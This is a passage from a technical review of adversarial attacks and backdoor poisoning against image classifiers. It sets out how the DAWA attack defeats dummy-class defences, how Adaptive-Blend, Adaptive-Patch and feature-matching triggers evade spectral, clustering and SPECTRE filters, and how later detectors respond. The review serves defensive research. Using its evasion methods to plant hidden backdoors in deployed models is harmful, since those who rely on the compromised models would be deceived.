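Suppose that an attack on a picture of a cat has reached a point where the logit for "cat" is 2, the logit for "dummy cat" is 5 and the highest of the others, "dog", is 4.5. By the usual test, the attack has succeeded, because "cat" no longer has the highest logit (2 − 5 = −3). But the defender reads "dummy cat" as "cat", and the prediction is still correct. Yu and colleagues replace the test with one that treats the pair as a unit:

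$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Here the left-hand side is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. This is positive because "dummy cat" still ranks above "dog", so the attack has not yet succeeded.

This mistake steers the search into the dummy class, which Yu and colleagues see as the main problem. It can also end the search too early. Standard AutoAttack drops a picture as soon as one of its component attacks succeeds. If it applies the usual success test to all 20 outputs, a picture that lands in its own dummy class counts as a success and never reaches the later attacks, including the one that targets specific wrong classes. The defender then maps the prediction back to the original class and records a correct answer.

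Early stopping might also explain an odd result at a high perturbation limit. At 32/255, four times the usual limit, AutoAttack left plain adversarial training with 0.39% accuracy and DUCAT with 6.74%. DUCAT's designers take this as a sign that the network has learned more general features of attacked pictures. But AutoAttack would produce much the same result if it had stopped attacking some of those pictures once they reached their dummy classes.

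### An attack on both members of the pair

The Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA), which Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, lowers the true class and its dummy together. It uses a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses,

$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\, y+K)$$

and the attacker moves the picture in the direction that raises L. The logits z̃ are the original ones divided by the gap between the top two, which stops the gradient from vanishing when the network is very confident. The weight α depends on which member of the pair is ahead:

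$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

With c = 2 and the logits from the example, α = 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.0025, so the attack puts 99.75% of the weight on "dummy cat". If the "dummy cat" logit later fell to 2.5 while the "cat" logit stayed at 2, the weight on "cat" would rise to about 27%.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the three logits up or down, ignoring the other 17 outputs. Both columns use the rescaled logits (4, 10 and 9).

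| Output | Logit | Loss on the true class only | DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dummy cat | 5 | +0.73 | −0.27 |
| Dog | 4.5 | +0.27 | +0.27 |

Following the ordinary loss mostly lowers the score for "cat", which is already too low to win, and raises "dummy cat" faster than "dog", so the attacker moves further from a real mistake. DAWA's loss leaves "cat" alone and narrows the gap between the other two. The attacker can only change these scores by changing the picture, so the actual movements will differ, but the loss now favours changes that bring a real mistake closer.

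When c is large, the weight acts as a switch, so each step works against only one member of the pair. In tests on CIFAR-10, the attack was strongest with c near 2 and weaker with a hard switch. Carlini's selective attack on trapdoors had a similar difficulty.

The corrected condition also counts "dummy dog" as a success, because the defender will translate it into "dog", so DAWA is not strictly a benign-only attack. Yu and colleagues describe the aim as reaching a different real class, but the version of their attack that aims for a chosen label raises the scores of both that label and its dummy. They do not report how many successes end in real classes and how many in dummy classes. Because DUCAT relabels suspicious pictures and never rejects them, an attack can succeed by reaching the dummy class of a wrong label. A defender who rejected every dummy prediction would prevent this, but would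 also lose the ability to recover labels.

### Robust accuracy under DAWA

Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT combined with three forms of adversarial training: the standard form; MART, which treats misclassified images separately; and a consistency method, which asks for similar predictions on two attacked variants of the same image. All the networks are ResNet-18, and the perturbation limit is 8/255. DUCAT's designers measured the first column of results, which is for the same training methods without dummy classes.

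| Dataset and training | AutoAttack, no dummies | AutoAttack, DUCAT | DAWA, 100 steps, DUCAT | DAWA with targets, 1,000 steps, DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
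| CIFAR-100, consistency | 25.39% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

On CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, DAWA reduces robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%. Three steps of DAWA reduce it more than AutoAttack's 4,900 steps.

The more important comparison is with the networks that have no dummy classes. Those networks did better under AutoAttack than the DUCAT networks did under DAWA in all six rows, by 7 to 17 percentage points. Adding dummy classes therefore seems to have made the networks less robust, not merely less robust than advertised. (DAWA has no dummy to aim at in an ordinary network, so AutoAttack is the fairer test there.)

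DUCAT keeps its higher clean accuracy, but this now looks like the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With plain training on CIFAR-10, it gained 5.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 17.2 points of robust accuracy. MART gained the least clean accuracy on both datasets (2.7 and 6.9 points) and also lost the least robust accuracy.

The paper's opening chart covers the same defence as the first row of the table but gives different figures: 35.60% for the 100-step attack, 26.42% for the longer one and 56.80% for AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference. They probably copied the table's AutoAttack and PGD results, which match, to the second decimal place in all six rows, the three-run averages that DUCAT's designers published. The chart may come from a fresh run on a single network. On either set of figures, the longer attack leaves DUCAT well below the 46.74%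 of plain adversarial training.

If the PGD results are copies, they are also a poor baseline for DAWA, which uses momentum and a different schedule of step sizes. A better baseline is MIFPE, an attack that uses the same rescaled loss as DAWA but applies it only to the true class. Yu and colleagues ran MIFPE for 100 steps with the same momentum and schedule as DAWA. The first network in the table kept 65.14% accuracy under MIFPE and 32.01% under DAWA, so attacking the dummy class as well accounts for the 33-point difference, though some of it could be due to early stopping if MIFPE kept the first picture that passed the usual test.

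The C&W attack was weaker still, at 73.03%. It typically targets only the margin between the true class and the strongest competing class. Against DUCAT, that competitor is usually the dummy class, which would explain why C&W did worse than PGD, at 62.71%. On the MART version, where DUCAT had changed the network less, the two attacks were almost equally strong.

A simpler control would be to take the higher logit in each pair as the score for that class, which turns the 20 outputs into 10, and then run AutoAttack unchanged. The usual test and the corrected one are identical for the resulting network. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the combined output would not be enough, because the loss would not be designed to avoid the dummy class, but they report no experiment. Running one would show whether evaluators need a new attack for dummy classes or only need to include the defender's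 mapping in the model they attack.

### The hidden pairing

DUCAT's designers do not appear to have replied to DAWA, but they had anticipated an attacker who knows about the dummy classes. They assume that this attacker has the architecture, parameters, gradients and training data, and can see that the network has twice the expected number of outputs, but does not know which dummy class corresponds to which real class. The designers argue that this mapping is not part of the network's computation, and that a defender can shuffle the outputs so that class y + K is no longer the dummy for class y. They accept that an attacker might work out the pairs with repeated queries.

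The first argument depends on how the defender writes the program. In her 2021 version of Target Training, Lindqvist implemented the equivalent step as a final layer with no weights, and assumed that the attacker knew how the defence worked.

Shuffling doesn't help much either, because two-hot labels reveal the pairing. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten real classes with ten dummies, but the network has learned to give a clean picture about 75% for its real class and 25% for the dummy. An attacker can run a few ordinary photographs of cats through the network and note the two highest outputs, of which the higher is "cat" and the other is "dummy cat". A few dozen pictures should be enough to identify all ten pairs, allowing for the network's mistakes. The attacker doesn't need a complete list, because for any one picture it is usually enough to lower the two outputs that were highest before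 the attack.

An attacker who sees only the system's final labels doesn't need to account for the pairing of real and dummy classes. The defender has already mapped each dummy class to its real class, so a changed label means the attack has succeeded. However, attacks that use only labels need many queries.

DUCAT's designers also tested a way around the mapping. The attacker ran ten steps of PGD towards a random target class, either real or dummy, instead of accepting any change of output. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, DUCAT's accuracy was 65.10% under the untargeted attack, 70.23% with real targets and 70.77% with dummy targets. They conclude that an attacker would do better with untargeted attacks.

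However, random targets are a weak attack on any network, since many of the chosen labels are hard to reach. The network without dummy classes scored 51.81% under untargeted PGD and 73.02% with random targets. A stronger test would target each of the nine wrong labels and count the attack on an image as successful if any of them worked, as the corresponding part of AutoAttack does on an ordinary network.

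The same results contain an early sign of what DAWA later found. An attack aimed at a wrong real class is hardly affected by the dummy for the true class, so it gives a fairer comparison between networks with and without DUCAT. The table shows how many percentage points each network's accuracy fell below its accuracy on clean images when the attack targeted a random real class.

| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Points lost, no dummies | Points lost, DUCAT |
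|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.9 | 18.6 |
| Consistency | 9.2 | 17.1 |
| MART | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| TRADES | 7.0 | 4.1 |

DUCAT roughly doubled the damage for plain and consistency training, the two methods with the largest reported gains from it under AutoAttack. These two also lost the most under DAWA. With MART, the damage was slightly smaller than without dummies, and MART did best of the three against DAWA. Yu and colleagues did not test TRADES, for which DUCAT had shown almost no benefit.

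## Poisoned data that imitates benign features

Defenders who build trapdoors, attractors or dummy classes choose where the hostile region will be, but those who receive a poisoned training set have to find a region that the attacker may have left behind. Defenders who use filters based on latent separability expect two clusters in the class that the attacker targets and one in every other class. They train a network on the untrusted data, search each class for a second cluster, delete any they find and train a new network on the rest.

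### A spectral filter, step by step

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in which a class is unusually spread out. For each picture xᵢ with a given label, the defender computes the feature representation R(xᵢ) and subtracts the class average R̄. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, then finds the direction v along which these differences vary most. The suspicion score is the squared position along that direction:

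$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

A defender who expects at most n poisoned pictures in the class deletes the 1.5n with the highest scores.

A small example has a class of ten pictures and a network with only two features, one for the trigger and one for something natural, such as pose. Eight pictures are clean. Their trigger feature is 0, and their pose feature is +1 in four pictures and −1 in the other four. The two poisoned pictures have a trigger feature of 5 and a pose feature of 0. The class average is therefore (1, 0). The squared differences from this average sum to 8 × 1² + 2 × 4² = 40 along the trigger feature and 8 along the pose feature, so v points along the trigger feature.

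The table compares this case with one in which the attacker has reduced the trigger feature to 1.

| Trigger feature of poisoned pictures | Spread along trigger | Spread along pose | Clean score | Poisoned score | Pictures deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 2 poisoned, 1 clean |
| 1 | 1.6 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 clean |

In the second row, v aligns with the pose feature instead of the trigger feature, and the poisoned pictures are the least suspicious in the class. This switch happens when the trigger feature falls below about 2.2. An attacker can therefore beat this filter by making the trigger vary less than some natural feature does, without making poisoned and clean samples identical.

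Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable along v if their averages are far enough apart,

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² bounds the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% poison the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 3% about 14. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the toy example the filter works at a distance of 5, although the condition asks for 5.5.

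On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, with triggers as small as one pixel, to a class of 5,000. Adding aeroplanes labelled as birds raised the largest singular value of the bird class by 35% and the second largest by only 8%, as expected if the poison adds a single new direction of variation. In their main tests with 500 poisoned pictures, the filter missed at most seven. On the retrained network, the backdoor succeeded at most one percentage point more often than on a network trained without poison. The filter found nothing when they ran it on raw pixels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code.

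Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, search for the clusters directly. They compress the last hidden layer's activations to a few dimensions and split each class in two with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender needs a further test. The defender can suspect a cluster that is much smaller than the other, or suspect the whole class if its silhouette score exceeds a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15.

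### Why ordinary triggers stand out

Ordinary training doesn't require the network to represent two pictures with the same label similarly. Suppose the score for "dog" is the sum of a dog feature and a trigger feature. A real dog with features (6, 0) and a poisoned cat with features (0, 6) get the same score but lie 8.5 units apart. The poisoned cat still looks like a cat, so the trigger feature must outweigh the evidence for "cat", which pushes the two pictures' features further apart.

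In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured how much information the representation of a triggered picture shares with that of its clean original. As they strengthened the trigger, the attack success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there, while the shared information fell to its minimum. The network had learned to recognise the trigger and ignore the rest of the picture.

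One early exception was the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). The spectral filter examined about 800 pictures, including 100 poisoned ones, and flagged 135. In most tests it caught none of the poisoned pictures, and at best it caught almost half. Choosing 135 pictures at random would have caught about 17, so the poisoned pictures were usually less conspicuous to the filter than the clean ones, as in the second row of the toy example.

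### Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to break that assumption. Their attacker alters a small part of the training set but cannot control how the victim trains the model.

The attacker adds a trigger to pictures from all classes but gives the target label to only some of them. These mislabelled pictures, called payload samples, create the backdoor. The others, called regularisation samples, keep their correct labels. A network that predicted the target label whenever the trigger was present would get the regularisation samples wrong, so it also has to use the rest of the picture. Qi and colleagues expect this to weaken the trigger's signal and mix it with ordinary features. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes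 the effect as coupling the clean and backdoor tasks.

Regularisation samples also make the backdoor less reliable. To compensate, the attacker trains with weak triggers that vary from image to image and saves the full-strength trigger for test time. This variation should also scatter the poisoned samples in feature space. Qi and colleagues built two versions of the attack for CIFAR-10.

| | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
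|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A Hello Kitty picture laid faintly over the whole image | Four different patches |
| Payload samples | 150 | 150 |
| Regularisation samples | 150 | 300 |
| Trigger in training | A random half of its 16 pieces, at 15% opacity | One of the four, at 20–50% opacity |
| Trigger at test time | The whole picture, at 20% opacity | Two of the four, fully opaque |

The attacker alters 0.6% or 0.9% of the 50,000 training pictures. A crude measure of the trigger's strength is its opacity multiplied by the amount of it shown. By this measure, the test-time trigger is about 2.7 times as strong as the training trigger in Adaptive-Blend and about five times as strong in Adaptive-Patch.

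### How the filters performed

Qi and colleagues tested the two filters above, along with SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn checks whether a class fits a mixture of two groups better than a single group. SPECTRE is a successor to the spectral filter that first estimates the natural variation of clean data and corrects for it. The table gives the share of payload samples that each filter removed. The non-adaptive patch attack uses the same patches as Adaptive-Patch but no regularisation samples.

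| | Blend, non-adaptive | Adaptive-Blend | Patches, non-adaptive | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no filter | 89.0% | 76.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Removed by spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Removed by activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Removed by SCAn | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Removed by SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 94.7% | 0% |

Clean accuracy was 91.6% under Adaptive-Blend and 91.5% under Adaptive-Patch, compared with 92.0% without poisoning. After filtering and retraining, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded at least 62% of the time and Adaptive-Patch at least 93%.

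The strongest evidence is the SPECTRE row, because SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from both non-adaptive attacks and almost none from the adaptive ones. Activation clustering removed nothing in any column, so the adaptive design can't explain its failure. Filters of this kind can also fail against simple attacks. When Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10 with an ordinary mislabelling attack, the network classified 19.9% of triggered pictures correctly. That figure was 19.7% after activation clustering, 20.2% after SPECTRE and 31.0% after the spectral filter. Removing the backdoor completely would have raised it to about 86%.

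Qi and colleagues also tested the ingredients of Adaptive-Blend separately.

| Design | Success rate, no filter | Removed by SPECTRE | Success rate after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Weak, varied triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Regularisation samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Regularisation samples contribute most to hiding the poisoned data, but they greatly reduce the attack's success rate. Weak, varied triggers recover much of that loss. Adding more regularisation samples hides the poisoned data better but lowers the success rate further. With 200 of them, SPECTRE removed nothing and the unfiltered attack succeeded 74.1% of the time, and the success rate fell to 56.5% with 450.

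The attacker also has to keep the number of payload samples small. With 1,000 payload samples, the filters began to work much better, presumably because such a common pattern leaves a strong signal regardless of the regularisation. But using few samples is not enough by itself to evade the filters, since SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison from a non-adaptive Blend attack with only 50 samples.

Results were less one-sided in other tests. On traffic signs, the spectral filter removed 43% of the Adaptive-Blend payload and 74% of the Adaptive-Patch payload, but it also deleted 18% and 25% of the clean pictures, respectively. With VGG-16, another standard network, it removed more than half of both payloads on CIFAR-10 while deleting only about 4% of the clean pictures. Even in the main CIFAR-10 tests, the clusters had not merged completely. Qi and colleagues still found some difference between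 clean and poisoned samples when they fitted the best straight boundary between them, using labels that no real defender would have.

### The attacks on other datasets and at test time

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) reran both attacks with ResNet-18 on four image datasets, using BadNets, the simple patch attack, as a comparison.

| Attack success rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
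|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 0.3% poison | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend, 0.3% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 54.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend, 5% | 53.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch, 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Adaptive-Patch, 5% | 30.1% | 66.7% | 41.6% | 20.2% |

Adaptive-Patch left the smallest traces in feature space of the ten attacks compared, but it succeeded more than 60% of the time in only two of its eight runs. Its small traces may therefore partly reflect backdoors that the network never learned. Tuning might help. Qi and colleagues reached a success rate of 85.7% on Imagenette, but only after making the training patches fully opaque and raising the payload to 1% of the data.

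The full-strength trigger may also make the attack detectable at test time. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poison, Adaptive-Blend's training samples had a silhouette score of 0.149, against 0.276 for the non-adaptive version. Tajalli and colleagues computed a second measure on triggered test images, and it was almost the same for the two attacks, at 2.10 and 2.08. So the poisoned training samples may be in the benign region while the test images that activate the backdoor are not.

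How well a defender can detect triggered pictures at test time depends on the trigger. STRIP, a detector that overlays other pictures on an input and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, caught 21.3% of Adaptive-Patch's poisoned training samples and 99.9% of its triggered test pictures, at a false positive rate of about 10%. An attacker could cut detection at test time to 5.3% by using a single patch, but the attack then worked only 25.6% of the time. STRIP did no better than chance on Adaptive-Blend's triggered test pictures.

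### Pulling malicious features towards the benign average

An attacker who controls training can ask for similar features directly. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, consider a dishonest cloud service that trains a network on a customer's data. The service trains the classifier together with a second network that designs a faint trigger for each picture, using the loss

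$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,\|f(x') - \bar f_t\|^2 + \beta N$$

L_cls is the usual classification loss on clean and triggered pictures. The middle term pulls the representation of a triggered picture x′ towards f̄ₜ, the average representation of clean pictures from the target class t. N is the number of pixel changes, each of size 1 on the 0–255 scale.

The attack succeeded on more than 99.8% of both traffic signs and celebrity faces, and it lowered clean accuracy by about half a percentage point. The customer never sees the triggered pictures, so has no poisoned training set to filter. Zhong and colleagues instead tested whether the customer could remove the backdoor by pruning neurons that clean pictures rarely activate. Without the middle term, pruning 504 neurons from the face classifier reduced the attack's success to 23.5% and clean accuracy by about 3 percentage points. When the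 term was included, pruning could not weaken the backdoor without also damaging clean accuracy.

They ran no clustering test, and a network that minimised the middle term perfectly might do badly on one. Suppose the representation has 512 uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1 across clean pictures. A typical clean picture then lies about √512, or 23, units from the average, while every triggered picture would lie exactly at the average. An outlier filter would miss this cluster unless it also flagged unusually central pictures. At the weight they used, α = 0.3, the triggered pictures' features were probably less concentrated than this.

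This approach seems to depend on the attacker controlling training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tests an attack with a similar feature-matching loss. The attack fails, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of transferring that similarity to a network that the defender trains without the loss.

### Backdoors that are entangled from the start

Contrastive learning trains a feature extractor without labels. It makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to give them similar representations and to keep different pictures apart. A user later adds a small classifier trained on labelled examples. Li and colleagues found that backdoors in such networks overlap with the target class even though the attacker does not try to make them overlap.

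Their measure, the entanglement ratio, treats the poisoned pictures as a class of their own. They mix equal numbers of pictures from every class, including the poisoned one, and then take separate clean pictures x from the target class and find the k nearest neighbours of each in feature space. The ratio for class c is the average share of those neighbours that belong to c:

$$ER(c) = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{number of the } k \text{ neighbours of } x \text{ in class } c\big]$$

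With one contrastive method on CIFAR-100, poisoned pictures and clean target-class pictures each made up about 31% of a clean target-class picture's neighbours. Each share would be 50% if the two groups mixed evenly and no other class came near. In networks trained with labels, the poisoned pictures were no closer to the target class than an unrelated class was.

For two of the three trigger types, the comparison is fair because both the contrastive and the supervised attacks altered only images that already belonged to the target class. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training rewards. With labels, a network can fit a poisoned image from the trigger alone. A contrastive attack has no label to exploit, so the trigger becomes linked to the target class only if the network represents both together. When they made the trigger very strong, it dominated the rest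 of the image, and both the entanglement ratio and the attack success rate fell.

The effect on filters varied with the trigger. At a false positive rate of 1%, SCAn caught 28.0% of poisoned pictures in the contrastive case and 66.5% in the supervised case when the trigger changed the picture's frequencies. When the trigger was a patch, it caught 63.3% and 71.8%. Backdoors in self-supervised networks don't always blend in with clean data. *DSBA* (2026) plots the features of an earlier attack, BadEncoder, as two distinct clusters, and proposes a new attack whose poisoned samples merge with the clean ones.

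### Why every filter needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues, whose hat trigger was described earlier, make a more general argument. Two identical datasets could both contain many cats wearing hats, even though the photographers happened to photograph cats in hats for one and an attacker pasted the hats on in the other. A filter that sees only the data must give the same answer for both, so it either deletes benign pictures or misses an attack. To do better, it needs an assumption about what natural data or attacks look like.

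Some backdoors need no attacker during training. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs label it "tennis ball", and cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other classes made a classifier label them "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering scored sets of pictures containing such natural backdoors no higher than clean sets.

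Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and name a weakness of each assumption.

| Assumption | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in feature space | Qi and colleagues' attacks reduce the separation |
| The trigger is small or has a known form | An attacker can use a larger, natural-looking object |
| Poisoned samples do not help accuracy on clean data | Poisoned samples with correct labels can help it |
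| Useful natural features appear in more pictures than the attacker can alter | Networks also need many rare features |

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average margin in favour of the given label, on pictures with some feature, when k training pictures have that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

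$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

An effective backdoor raises g from a low value to a high one, so its strength must be large somewhere in between. The argument is that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger.

To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then deleted the 10% of pictures that seemed most likely to carry the strongest feature (20% in one heavily poisoned case). In all eight test settings, accuracy on triggered pictures came within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. The drawbacks were the computation required and a loss of 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points in clean accuracy.

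This assumption can also fail. In one setting with 5% poison, half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test the method on Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, which would be harder cases. The regularisation samples in these attacks probably lower the trigger's strength, and the full trigger never appears in the training data.

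In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can work against every backdoor without some knowledge of the attacker, unless the set of possible inputs is very small. They add that this does not rule out detection in specific scenarios.

Qi and colleagues' attacks are therefore evidence against defences that depend on latent separability, but not directly against other defences. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), for instance, reports 98% detection of Adaptive-Blend. Defenders can also use trusted clean pictures. In Qi and colleagues' own tests, a method that retrains the network with such pictures cut the success rate of Adaptive-Blend from 76.5% to 9.5% and that of Adaptive-Patch from 97.5% to 19.5%, but lowered clean accuracy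 by about ten points.

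## Backdoor defences tested against imitation of benign features

Adaptive-Blend's imitation of benign features hid its poisoned samples from most filters but also made the backdoor less reliable. If such imitation always weakened a backdoor, the attacks that filters miss would be less dangerous. The evidence that imitation weakens backdoors is mixed, and much of it comes from adaptive attacks built by the designers of the defence under test, who may not have tried as hard as a real attacker would to make them succeed.

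### A backdoor without orthogonal features

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduces FeatureRE, a detector that inspects a trained network instead of its training data. It is based on the idea that a working trigger produces the target label whatever else the picture shows. The activations that carry the trigger should then be independent of the others, or "orthogonal" to them. If so, setting a small group of neurons to certain values forces the target label on any picture.

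FeatureRE searches for those neurons and values. Let a be the late-layer activations of a clean picture, m a mask that selects some of the neurons, t the values to put there and B the remaining layers of the network. The defender solves

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ L\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\ y_t\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors element by element and y_t is the suspected target label. The mask can cover only about 5% of the features, and a second network has to produce the values in t by slightly altering real pictures. The defender needs ten clean pictures per class, and reports a backdoor if the result sends more than 80% of pictures to the target label. On CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each of four attacks, FeatureRE classified between 93% and 98% of the networks correctly.

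Wang and colleagues designed the adaptive attack themselves. Their attacker controls training and adds a loss term that penalises the network if two different clean pictures give similar outputs once the trigger's activation values are mixed in. This makes the trigger less likely to override everything else in the picture.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | BadNets | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.67% | 87.36% |
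| Attack success rate | 99.98% | 94.34% |
| Networks classified correctly by FeatureRE | 98% | 65% |

(The paper's own table swaps the figures 93.67% and 94.34%, which makes little difference.)

FeatureRE's 65% accuracy on the adaptive test is only 15 percentage points higher than a detector would score by never reporting a backdoor. If this test also used 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks and produced one false alarm, as the BadNets test did, FeatureRE found only 7 of the 20 backdoors.

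Wang and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy and success rate as confirmation that a network without orthogonality mixes benign and backdoor features and performs worse as a result. One attack at one setting is weak evidence for that. The backdoor still worked 94% of the time, and a six-point loss in clean accuracy reveals the attack only if the victim knows what accuracy to expect. The loss term also has no adjustable weight, so a better-tuned attack might reduce accuracy and success rate less. Zhong and colleagues' feature-matching attack, which also needs control of training, lowered clean accuracy far less, but they did not test it against FeatureRE, and it may leave the trigger's features orthogonal.

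### Following a picture through the layers

One response is to measure something the attacker has not imitated. The filters that Adaptive-Blend evades check a single late layer, but a poisoned picture passes through earlier layers first. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) follows each picture through the whole network.

At every layer, the detector sorts a set of clean reference pictures by their distance from the new picture, nearest first, and records the position of the first one from the predicted class. For a genuine picture of an aeroplane, another aeroplane tends to be near the top of the list at every layer. A picture of a cat with a trigger for "aeroplane" is closest to other cats in the early layers and gets close to aeroplanes in later ones. Suppose a network has four layers and the positions are as follows.

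| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine aeroplane | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Triggered cat | 40 | 35 | 12 | 1 | 39 |

The two do not differ at the last layer, but the triggered cat has a much higher sum. Mo and colleagues found that triggered pictures had higher sums than clean pictures of the target class in all six attack settings they plotted.

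The same group's earlier detector, TED, fitted one model of normal behaviour to the sequences from all classes, so a triggered picture could pass by resembling clean pictures of any class. TED-LaST fits a separate model for each predicted class, using 200 clean pictures per class. It also weights each layer by how well it separates that class from the others, from 0 for the worst layer to 1 for the best.

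Mo and colleagues' precision and F1 scores (F1 combines precision with the detection rate) imply that TED-LaST caught about 93% of Adaptive-Blend's triggered pictures on CIFAR-10 and 91% of Adaptive-Patch's, with false positive rates of 5% to 6%. TED caught about 57% and 70%, respectively. TED-LaST may improve on training-set filters partly because it checks pictures at test time, when the trigger is at full strength. Tajalli and colleagues' measurements suggest that Adaptive-Blend's disguise is much weaker then.

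Qi and colleagues designed those two attacks to defeat other defences. Mo and colleagues also built stronger attacks, in which the label a trigger produces depends on the original picture's class or the trigger's strength. They report precision above 90% and F1 above 85% against all of them. But none of these attacks tries to imitate the benign path. Doing so would probably be hard for an attacker who can only poison data, because early layers respond largely to what a picture looks like, and the cat would have to resemble an aeroplane in those layers too. An attacker who controls training could add a term to the loss that rewards imitating the path.

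The same experiments roughly indicate what the attacker loses by using the disguise. In the table, "disguised" means that the attacker trains with partial triggers and adds correctly labelled pictures that contain the trigger, as in Adaptive-Blend.

| Attack | Success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain square trigger | 99.8% | 86.4% | 100% | 92.9% |
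| Disguised | 69.7% | 82.6% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Disguised, label depends on original class | 79.0% | 79.1% | 100% | 96.9% |
| Disguised, label also depends on trigger strength | 84.1% | 78.8% | 100% | 99.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the disguised attacks are less reliable and reduce clean accuracy more. On traffic signs, they seem to have neither drawback. The rows also differ in the trigger and, in some cases, the amount of poison, so the disguise may not account for all of the CIFAR-10 losses. Clean accuracy on traffic signs rises from 92.9% to 99.8% after poisoning. Poisoning should not cause such a rise, which suggests that training runs vary by several points for other reasons.

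### Searching outside a class's own features

Some detectors look for a class that is suspiciously easy to reach. For each class, MMBD searches for an input that makes that class's logit exceed all the others by the largest possible margin. A backdoor should make this margin unusually large for its target class. But some classes have large margins because of strong natural features, and a faint backdoor may not raise its target class's margin above theirs.

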